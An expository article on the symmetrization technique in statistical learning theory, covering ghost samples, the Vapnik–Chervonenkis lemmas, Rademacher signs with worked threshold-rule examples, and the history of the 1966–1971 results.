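# Symmetrization with a ghost sample and random signs in proofs of uniform convergence

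## Why one trained model needs a guarantee for the whole class

Symmetrization is a proof technique in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule that fits past examples will also work on new ones. Anyone who trains a model can count how often it errs on the training data, but they usually want to know how often it will err on new data. Symmetrization bounds the difference between these two error rates simultaneously for every rule that training could have produced. The proof compares the training data with an imaginary second batch and swaps examples between the batches at random. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, used the argument to work out when the frequencies of many events, all measured on one sample, approach their probabilities together.

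Training picks a rule using the same data later used to score it. This is why the guarantee covers every possible rule, even though training returns only one.

### The learning setting

A learner receives a sample of n examples, Z_1, ..., Z_n, drawn independently from one unknown probability distribution. In classification, each example is a pair consisting of an input X and its correct label Y. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine a newcomer to a Pacific island who notes the color and softness of some papayas, tastes them, and then wants to tell good papayas from bad ones at the market. The theory assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, so the papayas may come in any mix.

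A hypothesis h is a candidate rule. The hypothesis class H is the set of all rules the learning method could return, and the learner must settle on it before seeing the data. A loss ℓ(h, z) between 0 and 1 measures how badly h does on the example z; the usual choice in classification is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Each hypothesis thus has its own function z ↦ ℓ(h, z), and these functions together form the loss class. Two averages of the loss matter:

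R(h) = E ℓ(h, Z), the true error, or risk

R̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h, Z_i), the training error, or empirical risk

The generalization gap is R(h) − R̂(h). The learner can compute only the training error R̂(h), so the obvious choice is the hypothesis ĥ that minimizes it. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik calls this the principle of empirical risk minimization and counts least squares and maximum likelihood as instances.

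### A bound for one function, and how training breaks it

Take a single hypothesis h and fix it before drawing the sample. Its losses on the n examples are independent numbers in [0, 1] with mean R(h), and the training error is their average. Hoeffding's inequality of 1963, which generalized an earlier bound of Chernoff's, limits how far such an average strays from its mean:

P( |R(h) − R̂(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

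If we set the right side equal to a failure probability δ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ, the two errors differ by at most √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ). For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.0136. It doesn't depend on how complicated h is.

The formula does not apply to ĥ, because ĥ depends on the entire sample and so its losses on Z_1 and Z_2 are in general no longer independent (Sutherland, 2025, *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*). An example in *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) shows that this dependence matters.

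Let the inputs be uniform on [0, 1], with correct label −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upward. Suppose the learner returns a lookup table that gives the recorded label for every input in the sample and +1 for every other input. Its training error is 0, the lowest possible, so empirical risk minimization may return it. But a new input almost surely matches none of the stored ones, so the table labels it +1. This is wrong on the lower half of the interval, so the true error is 1/2 however large the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a function fixed in advance with true error 1/2 has probability below 2e^(−5000) of labeling 10,000 examples perfectly, whereas the lookup table always does so because it is built from the sample.

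The problem is that the table's losses have mean 0 on the training examples and 1/2 on a fresh one. Dependence between the losses is not the cause, because the losses on the sample are all 0 and constants are independent. The problem is also not limited to tables. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David build the same kind of predictor for papayas and include an exercise to show that a polynomial with a cutoff can represent it.

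A test set solves this problem. If the learner sets aside 10,000 examples and never trains on them, ĥ does not depend on those examples, and the figure of 0.0136 applies again. But learning theorists want a guarantee that uses only the training data and holds before any training takes place, so that they can tell which classes are safe to search and how many examples the search needs. The proof by symmetrization introduces a hypothetical test set to obtain such a guarantee.

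### The union bound for a finite class

The standard solution is to require training error to be accurate for every hypothesis in H at once. If the gap is at most ε for every hypothesis in H, then it is at most ε for ĥ, no matter how the learner chose ĥ.

Suppose H has m members. For each of them, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a misleading sample, meaning one on which that hypothesis's two errors differ by ε or more. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their probabilities; this is the union bound. Adding up m equal terms gives

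P( max over H of |R(h) − R̂(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2m exp(−2nε²)

and so, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, 2m/δ is 40,000 and its logarithm is about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of about 0.023 on the gap. The bound would be 0.0136 for a single hypothesis and 0.030 for a million.

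We should expect some widening. At the single-function width of 0.0136, each hypothesis may miss with probability up to 5%, so as many as 50 of the thousand may miss on average. Empirical risk minimization favors low training errors, so it tends to select hypotheses whose training error is too low by chance.

In a sense, every class used in practice is finite, because a computer has finite memory. Sutherland applies the finite-class bound to an image-recognition network that takes up 100 megabytes. That is 800 million bits, so the class has up to 2^800,000,000 hypotheses, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 555 million. The bound then requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with probability one half, that empirical risk minimization comes within 0.2 of the best error in the class, which is a very loose target. Sutherland traces this large number to a weakness of the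 union bound, which counts two networks separately even if they differ by only 0.00001 in one parameter and so have almost the same error.

For an infinite class, the right side of the union bound is a sum of infinitely many copies of the same positive number, so it is infinite. The bound on the gap is also infinite, because its formula contains the logarithm of the class's size. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so any bound on the gap above 1 is vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing.

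### Uniform convergence

The property that the union bound establishes for finite classes makes sense for infinite ones too. A class has uniform convergence if, for every ε > 0,

P( sup over H of |R(h) − R̂(h)| > ε ) → 0 as n → ∞

where the supremum, sup, stands for the maximum, or for the least upper bound when no maximum exists. The law of large numbers already makes each hypothesis's training error converge to its true error. Uniform convergence is stronger because one sample size must serve for all of them.

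It also settles how well empirical risk minimization does. Let h₀ be the hypothesis in H with the lowest true error. The excess error of ĥ is the amount by which its true error exceeds that of h₀, and three lines bound it:

R(ĥ) − R(h₀) = [R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)] + [R̂(ĥ) − R̂(h₀)] + [R̂(h₀) − R(h₀)]

≤ [R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)] + [R̂(h₀) − R(h₀)]

≤ 2 sup over H of |R(h) − R̂(h)|

The first line adds and subtracts the same terms. The second drops the middle bracket, which cannot be positive because ĥ has the lowest training error in the class. The last line bounds each remaining bracket by the largest gap. So with the thousand hypotheses above, ĥ is at most about 0.046 worse than the best of them.

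The factor of 2 is slightly loose. Only the bracket with ĥ needs a guarantee for the whole class, since h₀ does not depend on the sample and Hoeffding's inequality bounds its bracket directly. The bracket with h₀ averages to zero over samples, so the expected excess error is at most the expected largest gap, without the factor of 2, as Sutherland (2025) shows in *Rademacher Complexity*.

Uniform convergence does not ensure that h₀ is accurate. No straight line fits curved data accurately, and uniform convergence over the class of straight lines guarantees only something close to the best line. Widening the class improves its best member but also makes it more likely that a poor rule fits the training data by chance. Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, fits polynomials of rising degree to a few points scattered around a cubic curve. The mean squared error on test data falls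 from 1.22 at degree 1 to 0.34 at degree 3. At degree 14, the training error is 0.00 and the test error is 778,473.

Uniform convergence is therefore sufficient for empirical risk minimization to succeed. Vapnik stresses that it is also necessary, but this holds only under a demanding definition of success. For example, suppose a class lacks uniform convergence and all its hypotheses have loss of at least 1/2 on every example. If we add one hypothesis with loss 0 everywhere, empirical risk minimization will always choose it, although the largest gap is as bad as before. A learner that uses another method can also have a guarantee that doesn't rely on bounding the worst case over a class.

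### Threshold rules: an infinite class that behaves well

The threshold rules on the real line are a simple infinite class. For each real number a, the rule h_a outputs 1 if x ≤ a and 0 otherwise. The inputs on which h_a outputs 1 form a ray, and these rays are the first example Vapnik and Chervonenkis give.

Rounding the thresholds makes the union bound applicable, but the resulting guarantee depends on the number format, which it shouldn't. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that 64-bit numbers turn an infinite class of this kind into a finite one. With at most 2^64 thresholds, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the guaranteed gap is about 0.049. With 128-bit numbers, it worsens to 0.068, though the learning problem has hardly changed.

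How large is the gap really? Suppose for simplicity that every correct label is 0. Then h_a errs exactly when x ≤ a. Its true error is F(a), the probability that an input falls at or below a, and its training error F̂(a) is the fraction of the sample at or below a. The largest gap over the class is the largest distance between these two curves. Glivenko's theorem, a classical result that Vapnik and Chervonenkis recover as a special case of their own, has this distance going to zero with probability one. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality adds a rate, which *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) gives in explicit form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

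sup over a of |F(a) − F̂(a)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

This is the same expression that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one function. At 10,000 examples it is again 0.0136, but it now covers infinitely many rules at once. The infinite answer therefore came from a weakness in the union bound, not from the thresholds. The inequality used here is about distribution functions on a line, however, and does not carry over to classes in general.

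Uniform convergence fails for some infinite classes. The second example in Vapnik and Chervonenkis is the class of all open subsets of [0, 1]. Suppose the inputs are uniform and we put a tiny open interval around each sample point. The union of these intervals is an open set that contains the entire sample, but its probability can be as small as we like. Like the lookup table, this set is built to fit the sample, so the gap between its frequency, which is 1, and its probability does not shrink with more data.

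Thresholds and open sets are both infinite classes, so the number of hypotheses cannot explain the difference between them. A better candidate is the number of ways each class can label a finite set of points. Moving a threshold within the gap between two neighboring sample points changes no label in the sample, whereas open sets can pick out any subset of the sample. But we cannot simply apply the union bound to the labelings of the sample, because two hypotheses that agree on every training example may still differ in true error, which depends on their predictions everywhere.

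### The order of the proof

Vapnik and Chervonenkis first replace the true error R(h) with the average loss of h on a ghost sample, a second independent sample of n examples that exists only in the proof. The problem then depends only on 2n points. Because all 2n examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, swapping examples between the two samples does not change any probability. The proof can therefore fix the points and treat only the swaps as random. Hypotheses that agree on all 2n points are now interchangeable, so the class reduces to a finite list of labelings. The growth function gives the maximum length of this list, which is 2n + 1 for thresholds. For each labeling, a tail bound much like Hoeffding's limits the probability that the average losses on the two samples differ greatly after random swaps. The union bound, which was useless for the infinite class, can then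 add up these finitely many bounds.

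## Replacing the unknown error with a second sample

The sample determines a hypothesis's training error but not its true error, so it does not determine the gap between them. For the earlier threshold rules, with inputs uniform on [0, 1] and every correct label equal to 0, h_a has true error a. If the sample's inputs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the rules with thresholds 0.31 and 0.59 both err on only the first two, so both have a training error of 0.5. Their true errors are 0.31 and 0.59, so their gaps are −0.19 and 0.09. Every threshold between these two has the same training error but a different gap. The class produces only five labelings of the four points but infinitely many gaps, so a union bound over the five labelings would not cover all the gaps.

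For thresholds this is a small problem, because the intervals between neighboring inputs shrink as the sample grows. It is much worse for other classes. The lookup table from the previous section and the correct rule agree on every training example no matter how large the sample is, but their true errors are 1/2 and 0.

Now suppose we draw four more inputs, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The rule with threshold 0.31 errs on one of them and the rule with threshold 0.59 on three. If we compare each rule's error rates on the two batches, instead of comparing its training error with its true error, the difference depends only on how the rule labels the eight points. Two rules that agree on all eight therefore have the same difference. Threshold rules can label eight points in only nine ways, so there are at most nine differences to consider. Even the class of all possible rules produces only 256 labelings.

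The second batch is the ghost sample. The average loss of h on it, written R̂′(h), is a noisy substitute for R(h), and the proof has to show that the noise has little effect. It can do this with probabilities or with expectations.

### The probability version

Lemma 2 of the 1971 paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis covers the first way. For n ≥ 2/ε²,

P( sup over H of |R(h) − R̂(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 P( sup over H of |R̂′(h) − R̂(h)| > ε/2 )

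The left side is the probability that the sample is misleading, meaning that at least one hypothesis has a gap larger than ε in either direction. The true error appears only on the left side.

To prove it, we draw the first sample and suppose that it is misleading. We then pick a hypothesis h* whose gap exceeds ε. If there are several, we can pick any of them, as long as the choice depends only on the first sample.

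Next, draw the ghost sample. From its point of view h* is an ordinary fixed function, so R̂′(h*) is an average of n independent losses with mean R(h*). A random quantity between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so this average has variance at most 1/(4n). Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that a random quantity lands more than t from its mean by its variance divided by t². With t = ε/2,

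P( |R̂′(h*) − R(h*)| > ε/2 ) ≤ (1/(4n)) / (ε²/4) = 1/(nε²) ≤ 1/2

Because n ≥ 2/ε², the ghost error of h* lies within ε/2 of its true error with probability at least one half. When it does, the training error and ghost error of h* are more than ε/2 apart, since the training error is more than ε away from the true error. The largest difference over the class is at least as big as the difference for h*, so it also exceeds ε/2.

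Every misleading first sample therefore has at least an even chance of meeting a ghost sample that exposes it. Averaging over all first samples gives

P( sup over H of |R̂′(h) − R̂(h)| > ε/2 ) ≥ ½ P( sup over H of |R(h) − R̂(h)| > ε )

and multiplying by 2 gives the lemma. First samples that are not misleading may also produce large differences, but the proof can ignore them because they only add to the left side.

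The web page *Symmetrization (where we start seeing ghost samples)* proves a one-sided version with the same constants, for R(h) − R̂(h) without the absolute value. This version covers the case where the training error is lower than the true risk. The proof takes h* to be the hypothesis with the largest gap, but an infinite class may not have one. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoid this problem by taking any hypothesis whose gap is above ε.

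### Why the two samples must be independent

Chebyshev's inequality applies here only if the hypothesis is chosen without reference to the data used to test it. The proof selects h* because its training error is far from its true error, so the inequality has to be applied on the ghost sample, which plays no part in the choice. Different first samples can lead to different choices of h*, but the bound 1/(nε²) is the same for every hypothesis, so it holds for whichever one is chosen. The proof never requires the ghost errors of all hypotheses to be accurate at once, which is the kind of uniform accuracy being proved.

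The lemma can fail if the two samples are not independent. Suppose the second sample is a copy of the first. Each example in it still has the right distribution, but every hypothesis has the same error on both samples, so the largest difference is always 0. If the class contains all the lookup tables, the largest gap between sample error and true error is at least 1/2 on every sample, so the lemma would bound a probability of 1 by 0.

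### Where the constants come from, and what they cost

The factor of 2 in front of the probability comes from the Chebyshev step, which holds with probability of at least one half. The threshold is ε/2 because the proof allows the other half of the discrepancy for the ghost sample's own error. The condition n ≥ 2/ε² is needed only to bring Chebyshev's bound down to one half, and for ε = 0.05 it requires at least 800 examples. With smaller samples, the final bound would be vacuous anyway.

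The factor of 2 in front loosens the bound less than halving ε does. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.05, Chebyshev's bound is 0.04, so a factor of 1/0.96, or about 1.04, could replace the 2. The rest of the proof uses tail bounds like Hoeffding's, whose exponents are proportional to nε², so after halving ε, four times as many examples are needed to reach the same exponent. Bottou (2014) lists the symmetrization lemma among steps that make the final bound conservative.

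Some of that loss is avoidable, because the ghost sample is never collected and so can be any size. A longer ghost sample has an average loss closer to the true error, so the proof can set aside a smaller part of ε for noise. Devroye (1982), in *Bounds for the uniform deviation of empirical measures*, obtained the exponent 2nε², the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single function. The proof must then count labelings on n² points instead of 2n. If the number of labelings grows like a power of the number of points, its logarithm roughly doubles, which weakens the bound only modestly when n is large.

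Constants are all that the replacement loses. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also prove an inequality in the other direction, as part of showing when uniform convergence fails. If neither sample is misleading by more than ε, every hypothesis has two error rates within ε of the same true error, so they differ by at most 2ε. A larger difference therefore requires at least one misleading sample, and the union bound over the two samples gives

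P( sup over H of |R̂′(h) − R̂(h)| > 2ε ) ≤ 2 P( sup over H of |R(h) − R̂(h)| > ε )

Together, the two inequalities imply that the largest gap goes to zero in probability exactly when the largest difference between the samples does. So if that difference does not go to zero in probability for some class, the class lacks uniform convergence.

### The expectation version

The second lemma bounds the average size of the largest gap:

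E sup over H of (R(h) − R̂(h)) ≤ E sup over H of (R̂′(h) − R̂(h))

The expectation on the left is over the sample, and on the right over both samples. The proof starts from the fact that the true error is the mean ghost error. Write E′ for the expectation over the ghost sample alone, with the first sample held fixed. Then R(h) = E′ R̂′(h), and since R̂(h) does not depend on the ghost sample,

R(h) − R̂(h) = E′ [ R̂′(h) − R̂(h) ]

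Taking the supremum over H leaves a supremum outside an expectation. Moving it inside can only increase the value:

sup over H of E′ [ R̂′(h) − R̂(h) ] ≤ E′ sup over H of [ R̂′(h) − R̂(h) ]

Averaging both sides over the first sample finishes the proof.

The supremum can be moved inside the expectation by Jensen's inequality, because the supremum is convex and a convex function of a mean is at most the mean of the function. Sutherland proves this step directly. For any ghost sample, each hypothesis's difference is at most the supremum, so its mean difference is at most the mean of the supremum. Since this holds for every hypothesis, it also holds for the largest mean difference.

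A coin toss shows how much the two sides can differ. Let f₁ be 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and let f₂ = 1 − f₁. Each function has mean 1/2, so the larger of the two means is 1/2. But whichever way the coin lands, one of the functions equals 1, so the mean of the larger value is 1. The second quantity is larger because it allows the function to be chosen after the toss. In the lemma, the worst hypothesis on the left side can depend only on the first sample, while on the right side it can depend on both.

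The inequality also holds with absolute values, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents it. In that form the loss is at most a factor of 2. For each hypothesis, the difference between the two samples is at most the sum of their two distances from the true error, and both samples have the same distribution, so

E sup over H of |R̂′(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ 2 E sup over H of |R(h) − R̂(h)|

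For a class with one hypothesis and a large sample, the actual factor is about √2. Subtracting one independent average from another doubles the variance, and the typical size of the difference grows with the square root of the variance.

### Choosing between the two versions

The expectation version is shorter and has no condition on n, no halved ε and no factor in front. It requires only that the expectations exist, whereas the Chebyshev step requires a bound on the variance of the losses. However, it bounds an average over samples, which does not determine how often a bad sample occurs.

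A separate tool supplies that. If losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions with this kind of stability, then keeps the largest gap close to its mean. Sutherland uses it to show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

sup over H of (R(h) − R̂(h)) ≤ E sup over H of (R(h) − R̂(h)) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

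With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the extra term is 0.0122. It doesn't depend on the class, so the richness of the class affects the bound only through the expectation. The probability version gives a statement about probabilities in one step and requires nothing stronger than Chebyshev's inequality, but its constants remain throughout the rest of the proof.

With either version, the learner never needs to collect the second sample. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the ghost sample as imaginary, because the proof only considers what would have happened if the learner had one. The left side of each lemma concerns the n examples the learner has. The right side depends on the unknown distribution, so no one can compute it, but the later steps bound it for every possible set of 2n points. A real second sample would be a test set,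 which would make the guarantee for the whole class unnecessary but use up examples that could have gone into training.

This step is now routine. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, a 2026 paper on combining many weak classifiers into a strong one, introduces a ghost sample and moves to the two-sample problem by "a standard symmetrization argument". *Symmetrization and Ghost Sample Infrastructure* documents a version for the proof checker Lean, with reusable ghost-sample machinery. Both lemmas assume that the supremum over the class has a well-defined probability or expectation. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) examines this technical condition.

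### From an exam to a theorem, 1966 to 1971

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began working together in 1962 at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow. By 1963 they had a guarantee, based on the union bound, for a finite number of decision rules. For three years they could not extend it to infinitely many rules, and some of their colleagues did not see why they needed a union bound.

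In *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (2015), Chervonenkis describes an argument with Yakov Khurgin in the summer of 1965. Khurgin held that an estimate valid for any fixed rule is valid for all rules, and so for the one the learner picks. Chervonenkis replied that a random person in Moscow is very unlikely to have syphilis, but the odds are different in a venereal clinic in the same city. On this view, searching for the best rule is like going to the clinic. Khurgin objected that this amounted to demanding uniform convergence, and was told that it did.

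In June 1966, Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a way forward by testing a linear classifier on a single point left out of its training data. The classifier, called the generalized portrait, was a forerunner of the support vector machine. In a space of k dimensions, its position depends on at most k of the training points. Suppose we train it on n + 1 points and then remove the last one. The classifier changes only if its position depended on that point, which has probability at most k/(n + 1). Otherwise, the classifier trained on the other n points gets the removed point right. So its average error on a new point is at most k/(n + 1), or 2% for 20 dimensions and 999 examples. The bound holds even though the classifier is chosen from a continuum of rules. Vapnik thought the result too simple to publish, and it first appeared in their 1974 book.

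Chervonenkis then saw that an exam could replace the whole population in general, and that it could be as long as the training sample. He compared two equivalent experiments. In the first, the learner trains on a random sample and then sits an exam on a second random sample of the same length. In the second, someone draws a sample of double length and splits it at random into a training half and an exam half. In the first experiment, the exam result is close to the true error by the ordinary law of large numbers, and Lemma 2 makes this precise. The second involves only finitely many points, so the earlier argument for finitely many rules works again. Chervonenkis recalls that the growth function dates from the same day. By the end of July 1966, he and Vapnik had drafted a proof that slow growth is enough for uniform convergence, as well as a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

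Publication took longer. According to Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis submitted a short announcement in 1966 to the *Doklady*, the proceedings of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, hoping that Andrei Kolmogorov would present it. Kolmogorov passed it to Boris Gnedenko, another leading probabilist, who told them their work was not statistics. The director of their institute, Vadim Trapeznikov, eventually presented the note, and the journal gives 6 October 1967 as the date of receipt. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1968), in *The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events*, had to fit the whole theory into three pages.

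Bottou's *In hindsight* describes this note as historically more interesting than the famous 1971 paper, because the page limit forced Vapnik and Chervonenkis to keep only what they thought essential. They kept their motive, writing in the introduction that anyone who builds learning algorithms needs a uniform law of large numbers. The note gives a detailed sketch of the proof that slow growth suffices and a minimal sketch of the proof for the necessary and sufficient condition, but it omits the proof of the counting result that the first proof relies on.

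The full proofs reached the journal *Theory of Probability and Its Applications* on 7 May 1969 and appeared in 1971. Gammerman and Vovk date the writing to 1966, since authors usually submitted a full paper along with such an announcement so that referees could check it. They add that an enthusiastic review of the 1968 note by the American mathematician Richard Dudley helped secure permission to publish. The introduction to the 1971 version mentions only "many applications", without naming learning algorithms. Vapnik and Chervonenkis call the two halves "semi-samples" there and do not use "ghost sample", the term in later textbooks and lecture notes.

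## Random swaps between the two samples

Replacing the true error with the ghost error leaves the difference R̂′(h) − R̂(h), whose distribution still depends on the data distribution. Once the 2n values are fixed, this dependence disappears because, by symmetry, every way of dividing them into two halves is equally likely.

In the previous section, the sample was 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the ghost sample was 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The rule with threshold 0.31 errs on 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. There are 70 ways to divide these eight inputs into a sample and a ghost sample of four each. The sample contains none of the three errors in 5 of these divisions, one in 30, two in 30 and all three in 5. So the rule's error rates on the two samples differ by 1/4 in 60 of the 70 divisions and by 3/4 in the other 10. This calculation does not use the fact that the inputs are uniform.

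### Shuffling all 2n examples

Vapnik and Chervonenkis average over all (2n)! orderings of the combined examples, with the first n in each ordering serving as the sample. Each division into halves comes from (n!)² orderings, so this amounts to averaging over the divisions. If h errs on m of the 2n examples, the number k of errors that land in the sample follows the hypergeometric law, which describes drawing n balls without replacement from an urn with 2n balls, m of them marked:

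P(k) = C(m, k) · C(2n − m, n − k) / C(2n, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The two error rates are k/n and (m − k)/n, and the proof needs the probability that they differ by ε/2 or more. Vapnik and Chervonenkis bound it by 2 exp(−nε²/8) for every m. They leave out the derivation, which they call "a simple but long computation".

There is also a short one. The mean of k/n is m/(2n), and the difference between the two error rates is twice the distance between k/n and this mean. The error rates therefore differ by ε/2 or more only if k/n is at least ε/4 from its mean. Hoeffding's 1963 paper also covers draws without replacement, by comparing them with draws with replacement; Wellner (1993), in *Discussion of: Empirical Processes and Applications*, relies on this comparison for a result about resampling. Its consequence is that Hoeffding's inequality holds for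 k/n as it stands, and with ε/4 in place of ε it gives

2 exp(−2n(ε/4)²) = 2 exp(−nε²/8)

With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.088 for ε = 0.05 and about 7 in a million for ε = 0.1. It applies to one labeling of the 2n points, and the union bound over labelings comes afterward.

### Swapping within pairs

Each half must have n examples, so where one example lands affects the chances of the others. This dependence makes the hypergeometric law awkward to work with. In 1981, David Pollard simplified the proofs by replacing it with the binomial law, which describes the number of heads in independent coin tosses. If a separate coin toss assigned each of the three errors above to a half, all three would land in the same half with probability 1/4, compared with 1/7 under the hypergeometric law. Large differences are therefore somewhat more likely under the binomial law, but a binomial count is a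 sum of independent terms, so the standard inequalities apply to it directly.

If every example has its own coin, however, the two halves have random and usually unequal sizes. Gaenssler's *Introduction and some structural properties of empirical measures* cites Pollard's paper for a result about random sample sizes that grow without limit. The largest gap goes to zero in probability along these random sizes if and only if it goes to zero with probability one along the ordinary sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on.

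We match Z_i with Z′_i, toss a fair coin for each pair and swap the two examples if it lands tails. Swapping within pairs keeps the two samples equal in size even though the coins are independent. With four pairs, this gives 16 equally likely arrangements, instead of the 70 ways to split eight examples into two sets of four. Some information-theoretic bounds use the same pairing, with a random bit selecting which member of each pair the learner trains on.

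Write f for the loss function of h, so that f(z) = ℓ(h, z), and F for the loss class. The difference between the two errors is then

R̂′(h) − R̂(h) = (1/n) Σ [ f(Z′_i) − f(Z_i) ]

Swapping the i-th pair reverses the sign of the i-th term for every f in the class at once, because all hypotheses share the same examples. Random swaps therefore multiply the terms by independent Rademacher signs σ_1, ..., σ_n, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half.

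### The sign identity

For any fixed signs σ_1, ..., σ_n, the collection of signed sums

Σ σ_i [ f(Z′_i) − f(Z_i) ], one for each f in F,

has the same joint distribution as the collection of unsigned sums. To prove this, we swap Z_i and Z′_i in every pair with σ_i = −1. The 2n examples are independent and identically distributed, so the swapped list has the same distribution as the original one. Computing the unsigned sums from the swapped list gives exactly the signed sums from the original list. The two collections therefore have the same distribution, and so does anything computed from a whole collection, including its supremum.

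*Proof of the uniform convergence theorem for VC classes* (Zhang and Li, 2021) illustrates the identity for n = 2 with the signs −1 and +1. The table below shows all four sign vectors for the pairs (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.5), with the sample's input first in each pair. Its last three columns give the number of errors on the ghost sample minus the number on the sample.

| Signs σ₁, σ₂ | Sample | Ghost sample | Threshold 0.31 | Threshold 0.59 | Largest over all thresholds |
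|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| −1, +1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.5 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.6 | +1 | −1 | 1 |

On these four inputs, the largest difference is 1 under three of the sign vectors and 0 under the fourth, so a swap can change its value on given data. But its distribution over all possible draws stays the same because the four rows are equally likely.

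The identity holds for each of the 2^n sign vectors, so it also holds for a random vector chosen independently of the examples. If we instead looked at the data first and chose the signs to make every term nonnegative for some particular f, the signed sum for that f would be Σ |f(Z′_i) − f(Z_i)|, which has a quite different distribution.

Swapping within pairs also requires weaker assumptions than shuffling. The two members of each pair must have the same distribution, but that distribution may differ from pair to pair. Nobel (2022), in *Symmetrization and Contraction*, therefore states the resulting inequality for independent terms that need not be identically distributed.

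### The tail bound for a signed sum

Now fix the 2n examples and one function f, and let only the signs vary. The terms σ_i [f(Z′_i) − f(Z_i)] are independent, have mean zero and lie between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality for terms in an interval of length 2 bounds the probability that their average is t or more away from zero by 2 exp(−nt²/2). With t = ε/2,

P( |(1/n) Σ σ_i [f(Z′_i) − f(Z_i)]| ≥ ε/2 ) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/8)

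This is the 1971 bound again, with no hypergeometric sum to estimate.

The general bound is often loose, because pairs on which f takes the same value twice contribute nothing. If f takes only the values 0 and 1 and differs on k of the n pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives 2 exp(−n²ε²/(8k)). For a rule with a true error of 5%, about 950 of 10,000 pairs differ. At ε = 0.05, this gives a bound of about 1 in 10^14, whereas the general bound is 0.088.

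### How the ghost sample disappears

The expectation version of the proof has a further step that removes the ghost sample altogether. The Rademacher complexity of the loss class is

Rad(F) = E sup over F of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z_i)

where the expectation is over both the sample and the signs. It measures how closely the best-matching function in the class can follow random noise. The main inequality of the symmetrization argument is

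E sup over H of (R(h) − R̂(h)) ≤ 2 Rad(F)

The previous section bounded the left side by the expected largest difference between the ghost error and the training error. By the sign identity, that equals

E sup over F of (1/n) Σ σ_i [ f(Z′_i) − f(Z_i) ]

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so this is at most

E sup over F of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(Z′_i) + E sup over F of (1/n) Σ (−σ_i) f(Z_i)

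Each term involves only one sample of n examples. The first term is Rad(F) because the ghost sample has the same distribution as the original sample. The second is also Rad(F) because −σ_i has the same distribution as σ_i. The two terms add up to 2 Rad(F), which no longer involves the ghost sample.

Without the random signs, the split would give a useless bound on the expected largest difference. The bound would be E sup R̂′(h) + E sup (−R̂(h)), which is the expected gap between the highest and lowest training errors in the class. For the threshold rules with every correct label equal to 0, that gap is 1 at every sample size, since one threshold errs on every input and another on none. The errors on the two samples cancel only inside the same supremum. With random signs, each sum has mean zero by itself, so the two can be separated without losing the cancellation. Zhang, who gave the lecture,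 notes that this part of the identity received little time in class but is very important for the next step.

The same split is possible in the probability version. If the signed difference exceeds ε/2, at least one of the two sums exceeds ε/4, and Hoeffding's bound on the probability of this is 2 exp(−nε²/32). Reaching the same exponent as before therefore takes four times as many examples, but the union bound has to cover only the labelings of n points instead of 2n.

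### How much symmetrization loses

The factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. Let the inputs be uniform on [0, 1] and let the class contain every binary rule. For any sample, some rule is right on all the training examples and wrong everywhere else, so the largest gap is 1. Some rule also errs exactly on the examples with sign +1, which are half of the sample on average, so Rad(F) is 1/2 and both sides of the inequality equal 1.

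For other classes, the inequality gives only a trivial bound. Suppose each hypothesis errs on only a finite set of inputs, and every finite set is the error set of some hypothesis. All true errors are then 0, so no true error exceeds the training error. But Rad(F) is still 1/2 for the same reason as before, so the inequality bounds the gap by 1, when the gap is actually 0.

In this example, training error is a very bad estimate, but only in the harmless direction: some hypotheses err on the whole sample and almost nowhere else. Rademacher complexity does not distinguish between the two directions. If we count both, it can't be much larger than the gaps themselves:

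Rad(F) ≤ E sup over H of (R(h) − R̂(h)) + E sup over H of (R̂(h) − R(h)) + 1/(2√n)

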